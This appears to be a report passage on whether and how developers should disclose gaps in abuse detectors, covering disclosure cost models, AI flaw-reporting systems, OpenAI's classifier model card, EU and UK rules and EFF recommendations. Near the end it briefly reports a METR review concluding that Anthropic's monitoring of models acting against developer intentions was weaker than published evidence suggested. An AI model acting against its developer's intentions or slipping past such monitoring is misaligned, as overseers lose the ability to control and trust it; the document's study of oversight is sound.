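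One reason to publish flaws eventually is that private reports are easy to ignore. *Entries Tagged "disclosure"*, a page on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, describes researchers who told Brinks about flaws in an electronic safe. More than a year later, they said, the company appeared to have done nothing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Arora and others as showing that disclosure by third parties greatly sped up the release of patches.

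Security specialists have never agreed on how useful it is to publish known gaps. Schneier called full disclosure a "damned good idea" in a column, while Marcus Ranum asked in another whether it had made anyone more secure. According to a 2007 Microsoft blog post, *attackers vuln finders and exploits it just aint fair*, both were at least partly wrong.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned the doubt into a cost model. A researcher has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If he discloses it, the developer releases a repair, but many users install it late and attackers exploit them in the meantime. Call the cost of these public attacks *c*. If he stays silent, there is a probability *p* that a criminal finds the flaw later. The criminal and his associates then exploit it secretly, at a cost *s*, until somebody notices, and after that the public attacks follow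 anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

*p*(*s* + *c*) > *c*.

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones, *p* has to exceed 80%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla examined how quickly people were finding flaws in existing programs. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, discoveries should become rarer. He found so little decline that he could not rule out a constant rate, which would imply a practically endless supply of flaws and a tiny *p*. On the estimate most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws would be found within about three years.

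Even if criminals eventually found every flaw, keeping flaws secret would still postpone the harm. Economists usually treat a harm as 3% to 12% smaller for each year it is delayed. Rescorla calculates that, at a rate of 3%, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal would do at least 12% more harm than disclosure. At a rate of 12%, it would have to do at least 52% more. He considers such differences unlikely, since secret attacks tend to attract notice. He concludes that the evidence does not show enough gain in security to justify the effort of finding and disclosing flaws.

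Rescorla's critics disputed how he had weighed the harm from attacks. A mailing-list reply, also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, points out that secret attacks can be large, because a criminal could release a self-spreading program before anyone else knew of the flaw. Franz, writing on Bugtraq, objected that one major attack may do as much harm as thousands or even millions of minor ones. Rescorla had repeated his analysis with severe flaws only, but this doesn't answer Franz's objection, because it measured how fast people find those flaws rather than how much harm they do. The supply of severe flaws shrank slightly more slowly than the supply of flaws overall.

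In a 2004 exchange with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein argued that the benefit lies instead in what the security community learns from its mistakes. Rescorla partly grants this in his paper. He limits his conclusion to new instances of known kinds of flaw and accepts that research into new kinds may be worthwhile.

*p* is often much higher for abuse detectors than for software, because a software flaw may sit in a few obscure lines of code, whereas a detector's gap can cover a whole language or kind of abuse. The guard models that Kang and colleagues tested probably missed most impersonation, and impersonators would soon notice that nobody was stopping them. A narrow gap, such as one odd spelling that defeats the detector, is closer to Rescorla's case, and publishing it may well do more harm than good.

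Whether to publish a gap also depends on how repairs reach users. Rescorla notes that his calculation changes if a developer can fix a flaw without revealing it. A platform that runs its own detector can do this by replacing the old version for everyone at once, but the developer of a downloadable guard model cannot, because some operators will keep using the old version. Retraining is also less dependable than a software patch, since a new version can get worse at detecting one kind of abuse, as Llama Guard did with hate speech.

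Publication can also spoil the test that exposed the gap, because developers can then train on the published failures. An evaluator can limit this damage by publishing the failure rate and a few examples while keeping the rest hidden.

François and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for child abuse images. Trusted organisations, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would keep verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their detectors and receive results by type of content, without seeing the images. This would also ease a timing problem among competitors, since no company wants to be the first to publish imperfect figures without rivals' figures for comparison.

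Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to be much more open, including by releasing source code and trained models. They mention a review of published defences in which the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. They also want each developer to state a threat model, which specifies attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities. Stating a limit makes a claim testable. If a developer claims to catch threats in English, missing an English threat counts against the claim, unlike missing one in Hindi. If the developer claims only to "stop blackmail", nobody can say which result would refute the claim.

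### What developers leave out

Even academic researchers often omit the limits of their systems. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) revisit their review of 30 papers from leading conferences. In 47% of those papers, the researchers tested a system only in the laboratory and did not discuss its practical limitations. Carlini and colleagues write that most published defences against adversarial examples are quickly shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely, partly because people easily come to believe in a defence they have worked hard on.

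Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire argued in 2001 that a company with monopoly power will hide more about its system than is best for society, and that government agencies have a similar incentive. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes his later attempt to separate two motives for secrecy: hindering attackers and staying ahead of competitors, for instance by protecting trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence which motive it has.

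The market for child safety detectors fits Swire's account of monopoly. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and switching between them is costly for customers. Elsewhere, competition has encouraged openness. Hugging Face hosts more than two million AI models, and most have some documentation because developers choosing between similar models want to know how each performs. So not every developer reports too little when left alone, although the documentation may not mention any failures.

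A duty to publish only known gaps could also discourage testing, because a developer who never tests mixed-language threats has nothing to report and looks better than one who tests and finds a gap. The remedy is to publish the list of tests along with the results, so that readers can see which languages were not tested. François and colleagues similarly recommend that developers record which evaluations they carried out, even imperfect ones. Tests by outsiders also reduce the advantage a developer gains by not testing.

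### Five levels of detail

Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that Swire's model treated disclosure as the release of every detail, which supporters of disclosure do not want. A developer who publishes a gap can choose from at least five levels of detail. The table applies these levels to the detector that misses mixed-language threats.

| Level | What the developer publishes | Use to an operator | Use to a blackmailer |
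|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The detector misses some threats that mix English and Hindi | Knows what to look for | Gets a hint |
| Rate | Recall is 40% on these threats and 90% on English ones | Can decide how many reviewers to add | Learns the odds |
| Conditions | Most misses occur when the demand for money is in Hindi | Can send such messages to reviewers | Has less to search |
| Examples | Several threats that the detector missed | Can test another detector on them | Can copy or imitate them |
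| Working inputs | A template that gets almost any threat past the current version | Can reproduce the fault and check a repair | Has a ready-made tool |

Swire's model helps sort these into four cases by how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The examples from abuse detection are additions to his model.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
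|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: hash matching cannot find new pictures, as everybody in the field knows | Open source: recall by language |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: a working template for a gap that nobody can yet close | Information sharing: the same template, if other platforms can use it to repair their own detectors |

Under Rescorla's inequality, the case for publishing a gap also depends on how much detail is published. Suppose a gap would cause 125 units of harm if abusers found it first, and publishing a working template would cause 100. Publishing the template makes sense only if abusers have more than an 80% chance of finding the gap anyway. If publishing only the rate and conditions would cause 10 units of harm and still lead to a repair, the chance needs to be only slightly above 8%.

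Some evidence suggests that the difference between a description of a software flaw and a tool to exploit it is important. Rescorla cites research by Browne and others, who found that intrusions stayed relatively rare while attackers had only a description and increased dramatically once they had tools. Nobody in this literature reports a similar measurement for abuse detectors.

People who disagree about disclosure are often defending different levels of detail. François and colleagues ask for rates and conditions, such as error rates on AI-generated images or by skin tone, age and region, but not for examples, which would be illegal to possess. Carlini and colleagues, who write for researchers, want enough detail for others to reproduce any attack. Rescorla objects to routinely publishing individual software flaws, which correspond most closely to working inputs, so this objection gives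 little reason to withhold a recall figure.

Defenders of secrecy can accept disclosing that a gap exists and its broad rate while refusing to release a template. Richard Young made a similar choice with the new prompts he wrote to test guard models. This position is harder to maintain for a detector that works like Swire's hidden camera, because even a table of rates could reveal which conversations nobody is watching. A platform might reasonably share that table only with auditors.

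The levels can also overlap. A recall of 5% on threats in Welsh is formally just a rate, but it also shows abusers that they can usually evade detection by writing in Welsh. To limit this risk, developers can publish figures for broad groups of languages and give the finer breakdown only to operators whose identity they have checked. However, Welsh-speaking users then cannot see how badly the detector protects them.

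### What a delay changes

Operators need to know at once that a gap exists and how large it is, because blackmailers may already be exploiting it. A working template is useful mainly to the people who repair the detector, and they can receive it privately. It therefore makes sense to publish the warning first and the template only after the repair. Publishing both on the same date would either delay the warning or give blackmailers the template too early.

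Delaying publication works best when it ends in a repair that reaches everyone. Once a platform has fixed its detector, publishing the template does it little harm and lets other developers learn from it, but the template may still work on other detectors. Carlini and colleagues report that an adversarial example for one model will often fool another, even one with a different design and different training data. Whoever finds the gap may then have to warn several developers and choose a publication date that suits them all. A late date makes operators of repaired detectors wait for details they could safely have, while an early one exposes the users of whichever developer is slowest to make the repair.

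If the developer cannot close the gap, the detector is still as weak when the waiting period ends. A software vendor can often tell customers to switch off a faulty feature. The operator of an abuse detector can lower the threshold or have people read more messages, and both cost money. There is then a good case for publishing the rate, the conditions and these stopgaps while still withholding the template. There is little case for staying silent about the gap itself any longer, because a developer without a deadline can do what Brinks apparently did.

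### Flaw reports for AI systems

Researchers are now adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They take this broad definition from earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. By this definition, a guard model that misses mixed-language blackmail has a flaw even though nobody has broken into a computer.

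Most companies' reporting rules are narrow. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among those policies, 90% covered extracting a copy of a model and 71% covered prompt injection, while 45% covered harmful output and 27% covered jailbreaks. Missed abuse is closer to harmful output and jailbreaks, so someone who finds that a detector lets blackmail through may have nowhere to report it.

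Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies or incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, but only three let reporters stay anonymous. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a person who submits such an image as evidence may be committing a crime. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

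Longpre and colleagues built the reporting system FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs.

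*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres where organisations could subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its model Llama 3.3. The paper also calls for a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for testers who follow the rules in good faith.

AI flaws are harder to verify than ordinary software flaws. A model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a single missed message is weak evidence of a flaw. Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce a fault in an online service after an unannounced update. According to Longpre and colleagues, organisers of a public test at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 addressed this by having participants prepare statistically valid reports. Participants received model cards stating each model's purpose and scope, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

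A panel needs the developer's stated limits to judge a tester's report. Suppose a tester shows that a detector misses 30 of 50 randomly chosen mixed-language threats, a miss rate of 60% with a margin of error of about 14 points. If the model card states 90% recall in all languages, the tester has found a flaw. If the card already gives a recall of 40% for mixed-language threats, the tester has confirmed a known gap. If the card doesn't mention languages, the panel has to guess what the developer meant to promise.

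Under these proposals, information mostly goes from outsiders to developers. A report sent through FLARE-AI becomes public only if a recipient, such as an incident database, publishes it, and developers do not have to submit the gaps they find in their own tests.

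## What developers and platforms disclose

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published the first model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse material. Developers of general AI models had for years published these documents, which state a model's intended use, test results and limits, but makers of child safety tools had not. François and colleagues found that two products, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, make up the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclose using to find new abuse images. Neither came with a model card that would let a buyer compare their error rates.

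### Recall by age, race and sex

OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on access-controlled material from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Its card (OpenAI, 2026) reports an offline evaluation on labelled images and an online one on users' uploads. The card also has sections on how OpenAI removed duplicate images and chose which version to release. Both steps affect how far a reader can trust the scores, because copies of test images can end up in the training data, and the best of many versions may score highest partly by chance.

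The offline results include separate figures by estimated age, race and sex, and Rodriguez and colleagues drew attention to those for race. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the abusive images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups (10% to 16%).

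Chance is an unlikely explanation unless very few images had that tag. Even with only 50 independent images, the margin of error would be about 14 points, less than the 23-point gap to the nearest group. But abuse images often come in series that show the same child, so a few long series could strongly influence the result.

The figure does not show the cause. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the classifier might have trouble with darker skin, poor lighting, or kinds of images that were scarce in its training data. Their main conclusion is that images of abuse involving Black children could be more likely to go undetected in practice if the test set is realistic.

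They expect other classifiers to have similar biases, because researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can test it while other developers publish nothing. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, may perform quite differently. OpenAI's 61.3% is therefore not evidence that its product is worse than a rival's.

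An operator who reads the figure learns of the problem but has no simple way to fix it. To send images of Black children to human reviewers, a platform would need another program to pick them out, and that program would make its own errors. The platform could instead lower the threshold for every image. If the missed images scored just below the old threshold, this would catch many of them but also produce more false flags. If they scored no higher than ordinary family photographs, no workable threshold would help and OpenAI would have to retrain the classifier. An operator cannot tell which is the case from recall at a single threshold.

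The card also lists other weaknesses. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card includes results for both photographs and AI-generated images. Of the five levels of detail a developer can publish, it reaches rates and some conditions. It could hardly go further, because possessing examples is a crime in most countries.

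ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety software, calls the card a milestone, but ROOST has an interest in the classifier's success. Its moderation tool, Coop, offered the classifier from the day of release, and its founding president, Camille François, is one of Rodriguez's co-authors. Their praise for OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence than the figures they quote from the card, which are unflattering to the company.

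### Results on users' uploads

In the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool and estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, about 300 of them abusive. Reviewers would open 480 fewer images, and precision would rise from 30% to about 58%.

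A weakness that both tools share would not appear in this comparison. If both missed another 200 abusive images, every number in the example would stay the same. The two sets of 300 could also contain different images. The new classifier might find 50 images that the old one missed and miss 50 that the old one found, and a platform that switched would stop detecting the second 50.

The online figures could therefore look excellent even if there were still a racial gap, which only a test on labelled images can reveal. But the offline test can greatly overstate precision on a live service, where abuse is much rarer. ROOST reports that the card explains the difference in precision, which matters to any platform working out how many reviewers it needs.

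Three companies also tried the classifier before its release. Newsroom America gives one result from each.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a severe penalty |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of content |

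These figures cannot be ranked. A company can confirm a violation and still choose a milder penalty, so invideo AI's result does not imply a precision of 25%. Only SafetyKit's figure measures missed material, and its value depends on how the company collected its test cases. If an earlier detector found those cases, the test probably leaves out the drawings that are hardest to detect.

Outsiders cannot repeat either of OpenAI's evaluations, because one uses illegal images and the other private uploads. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of such tools. It has also given every outside detector in Coop a space for a model card, so customers who install an undocumented product see empty fields.

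### A guard model that anyone can test

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a written policy. OpenAI built them from its two gpt-oss models and uses a similar model, Safety Reasoner, internally. Its *Technical Report* (2025) on the pair contains one table on how well the models detect abuse and many more on their general behaviour.

| Model | Every policy label right (internal test) | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat |
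|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the internal test, a model scored a point only if it labelled a text correctly under every policy. The 46.3% score is hard to interpret because the report does not give the number of policies. If the model's errors were independent, it would be right about 86% of the time on each policy if there were five policies, or about 93% if there were ten.

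The test also scores different errors the same way. A model loses the point whether it misses a threat, flags a harmless joke, or files blackmail under fraud as well as harassment. The report doesn't separate these errors, although a platform would respond to each differently. It also doesn't break the score down by policy, so a buyer can't tell whether the model has more trouble with fraud or with self-harm.

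Training for the task raised the larger model's internal score by almost 14 points, but its F1 on each of the two public datasets by only about 2.5 points. Either the public datasets contain mostly easy cases or the internal test measures a skill they do not require, such as handling several policies together. OpenAI itself released the 2022 dataset and tested the models on it under its own internal policies, so the taxonomy is more likely to fit the labels. That dataset had also been online for three years, and the report does not mention a check for contamination.

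Readers could easily mistake other figures in the report for detection results. For sexual content involving minors, one table gives gpt-oss-safeguard-120b a score of 0.990. This score is the share of replies without unsafe content when OpenAI used the model as a chatbot and asked it for such material, so it does not measure recall. OpenAI states that the models are not intended for chat, and that it ran these tests because somebody might use them that way.

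The report also includes results in 14 languages, but they come from a translated exam of general knowledge. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba poorly will probably also miss more threats written in Yoruba, but OpenAI warns that the exam does not directly assess classification.

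The report states two limitations: the models sometimes perform worse than well-trained classifiers, and they are costly to run on a whole platform. These help an engineer decide whether to use the models, but neither identifies a kind of abuse, a language or a group of users for which the models work badly.

This matters less than it would for a closed product, because anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and test it on their own data. Shieldstral's developers did so when they measured how well gpt-oss-safeguard distinguishes neighbouring categories. OpenAI has disclosed the image classifier's weaknesses in more detail, but customers can check them only by running the service on their own traffic, where missed images go unnoticed.

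### Figures that sound like recall

Platforms usually publish less than this about the detectors they run themselves, and the figures they choose can be misleading. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and Al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed before any human saw it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. This figure counts only removed posts, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of all terrorist posts that the detector finds. If there were 1,000 terrorist posts, of which AI found 99, a user reported one and nobody noticed the other 900, the figure would still be 99%, while the detector's recall would be about 10%.

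Meta, Facebook's parent company, made a different claim in November 2026. It had been replacing human moderators with newer AI systems, and employees had told the *Guardian* that the result was a mess. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against content that breaks its rules, and found 10% more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

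If both figures are right, the systems on average make fewer mistakes and find more abuse than the moderators. But the quoted statement does not define a mistake or give the number of decisions, the policies or the languages in the tests. Both figures are also relative, so a 13% reduction in mistakes could mean a fall from 10% of decisions to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. A user's chance of wrongly losing a post would be ten times as high in the first case as in the second.

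The employees' accounts do not necessarily contradict Meta. They said the systems often fail to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Suppose human moderators make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in other languages. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in the other languages, the totals are 720 and 150. That is 870 mistakes instead of 1,000, a 13% reduction, but users who write in other languages are worse off. A table of errors by language would show whether anything like this has happened.

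The AI's advantage also depends on the human baseline. Employees said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. If Meta measured human performance in teams that no longer had time to read carefully, part of the AI's advantage would come from the job cuts.

Meta is defending a policy that saves it money, and the employees are describing a change that threatens their jobs, so neither side is neutral. The employees are also more likely to hear about wrong decisions than right ones. Harrison Dupré adds that, according to earlier *Futurism* reporting, Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse after users had reported them. These cases show that serious failures occur but not how often, so they cannot confirm or refute the 13% figure.

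### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. They have had to report once a year since February 2024, and the largest platforms and search engines have to report twice a year.

Early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own format and categories. In November 2024 the European Commission adopted binding templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Their qualitative section requires each provider to describe its automated tools, their precise purposes and any safeguards. The templates have applied since 1 July 2025. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules*, they mainly cover the amount of content removed, the accuracy of automated systems,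 the accounts closed and the moderation teams.

The first reports in the common format followed in 2026. They are machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports*, so a researcher can load figures from many platforms into one table. The Commission also aligned the categories in its public database of moderation decisions with those in the reports. Shared categories make comparison easier, but each platform still has to convert its own labels to the official ones, and two platforms may convert the same label differently.

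An error rate also depends on how a platform looks for errors. Suppose a detector removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Only some of the affected users appeal, and the platform restores 200 posts. Counting restored posts gives an error rate of 2%, although the true rate is 10%. If the platform then makes appeals harder and restores only 100 posts, the measured rate falls to 1% even though the detector hasn't changed. Meta's employees said that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected, which would lower a rate measured this way without making the detector more accurate. Having people check a random sample of removals avoids this problem.

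Neither method reveals abuse that the detector never flagged. To estimate how much there is, a platform would have to search its unflagged posts, which takes a lot of work when abuse is rare. Readers who want to know how much abuse gets through therefore need to check whether an accuracy figure covers all posts or only those the platform acted on.

The Act requires the largest platforms to report their accuracy indicators separately for each official language of the EU, which would reveal poor results in Hungarian or Greek that an overall average could hide. But Arabic, Turkish and Swahili are not official EU languages, so the requirement does not cover some of the languages in which researchers have found the worst performance.

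The duty also falls on the services that moderate content, not on the companies that sell them detectors. If five platforms buy the same classifier and it misses the same kind of picture, each will publish a figure for its own service, but none has to identify the common cause. A model card from the vendor would show it. François and colleagues say the lack of technical information about detectors has already halted a number of child safety programmes in Europe.

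### British accuracy standards

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the British regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against child abuse or terrorist material. To be accredited, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. The EU, by contrast, makes platforms publish their results whatever the quality.

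A pass mark protects users from very poor tools, but it may reveal little about who is at risk from a tool that passes. Suppose a standard required 85% recall overall. A classifier that found 61.3% of the abusive images of Black children and 88% of the other abusive images would pass with 85.3% if one abusive image in ten showed a Black child. It would fail if the standard applied to each group separately. Testing each group separately would require much more data, because a precise estimate would need several hundred images per group.

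### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's recommendations

Civil liberties groups tend to worry more about wrongful removals than about missed abuse. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked Meta documents reporting that the company's algorithms for terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, a precision of 23%, though read literally it would mean that most harmless Arabic posts were deleted. Disclosed percentages need a stated denominator to avoid this ambiguity.

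The foundation makes eight recommendations. Six are for companies:

- Use automated tools to help human moderators instead of replacing them.
- Be open about when and how automation affects decisions.
- Audit automated systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to languages with little training data, marginalised communities and conflict zones.
- Let users appeal and explain the context, and have people decide the appeals.
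- Assess the effect of moderation on human rights regularly and publish the results.
- Hold outside vendors to the same principles and audit them.

The other two are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, openly or in effect, and should not dictate technical choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. The first conflicts with the British power to impose accredited technology. Accuracy standards do not remove the foundation's objection, because it opposes the mandate itself, however accurate the tools.

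The recommendations would make some hidden gaps easier to find. For example, an audit in Arabic could reveal a precision of 23% that would not be visible in a worldwide average. But the foundation asks companies to publish their human rights assessments and does not explicitly ask them to publish the bias audits, so a company could follow the recommendations closely without disclosing its error rates by language. Auditing a vendor is also difficult if the vendor withholds its test results. OpenAI's card shows that a vendor can supply figures by group even when publishing the test images is prohibited.

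Audits depend on reliable labels. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak those languages. If the same few people also label the test data, the audit will contain their mistakes and can make a poor detector look good.

### Reviewers who see the withheld evidence

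Some evidence about a detector is too dangerous, private or illegal to publish, so readers have to rely on somebody who has seen it. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. The review concerns misbehaviour by AI models, such as acting against their developer's intentions, rather than abuse by users, but it suggests how much unpublished evidence can change a judgement.

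Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misbehaviour was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This one review shows that a reviewer can correct the public impression without releasing the examples behind the correction, though it cannot establish that withheld evidence is usually worse than published evidence. For most abuse detectors, a company could arrange such a review by giving an auditor confidential access to a random sample of flagged and unflagged items. For child abuse images, the auditor would also need legal authority to view them, which in practice means working through a body such as the National Center for Missing and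 Exploited Children.
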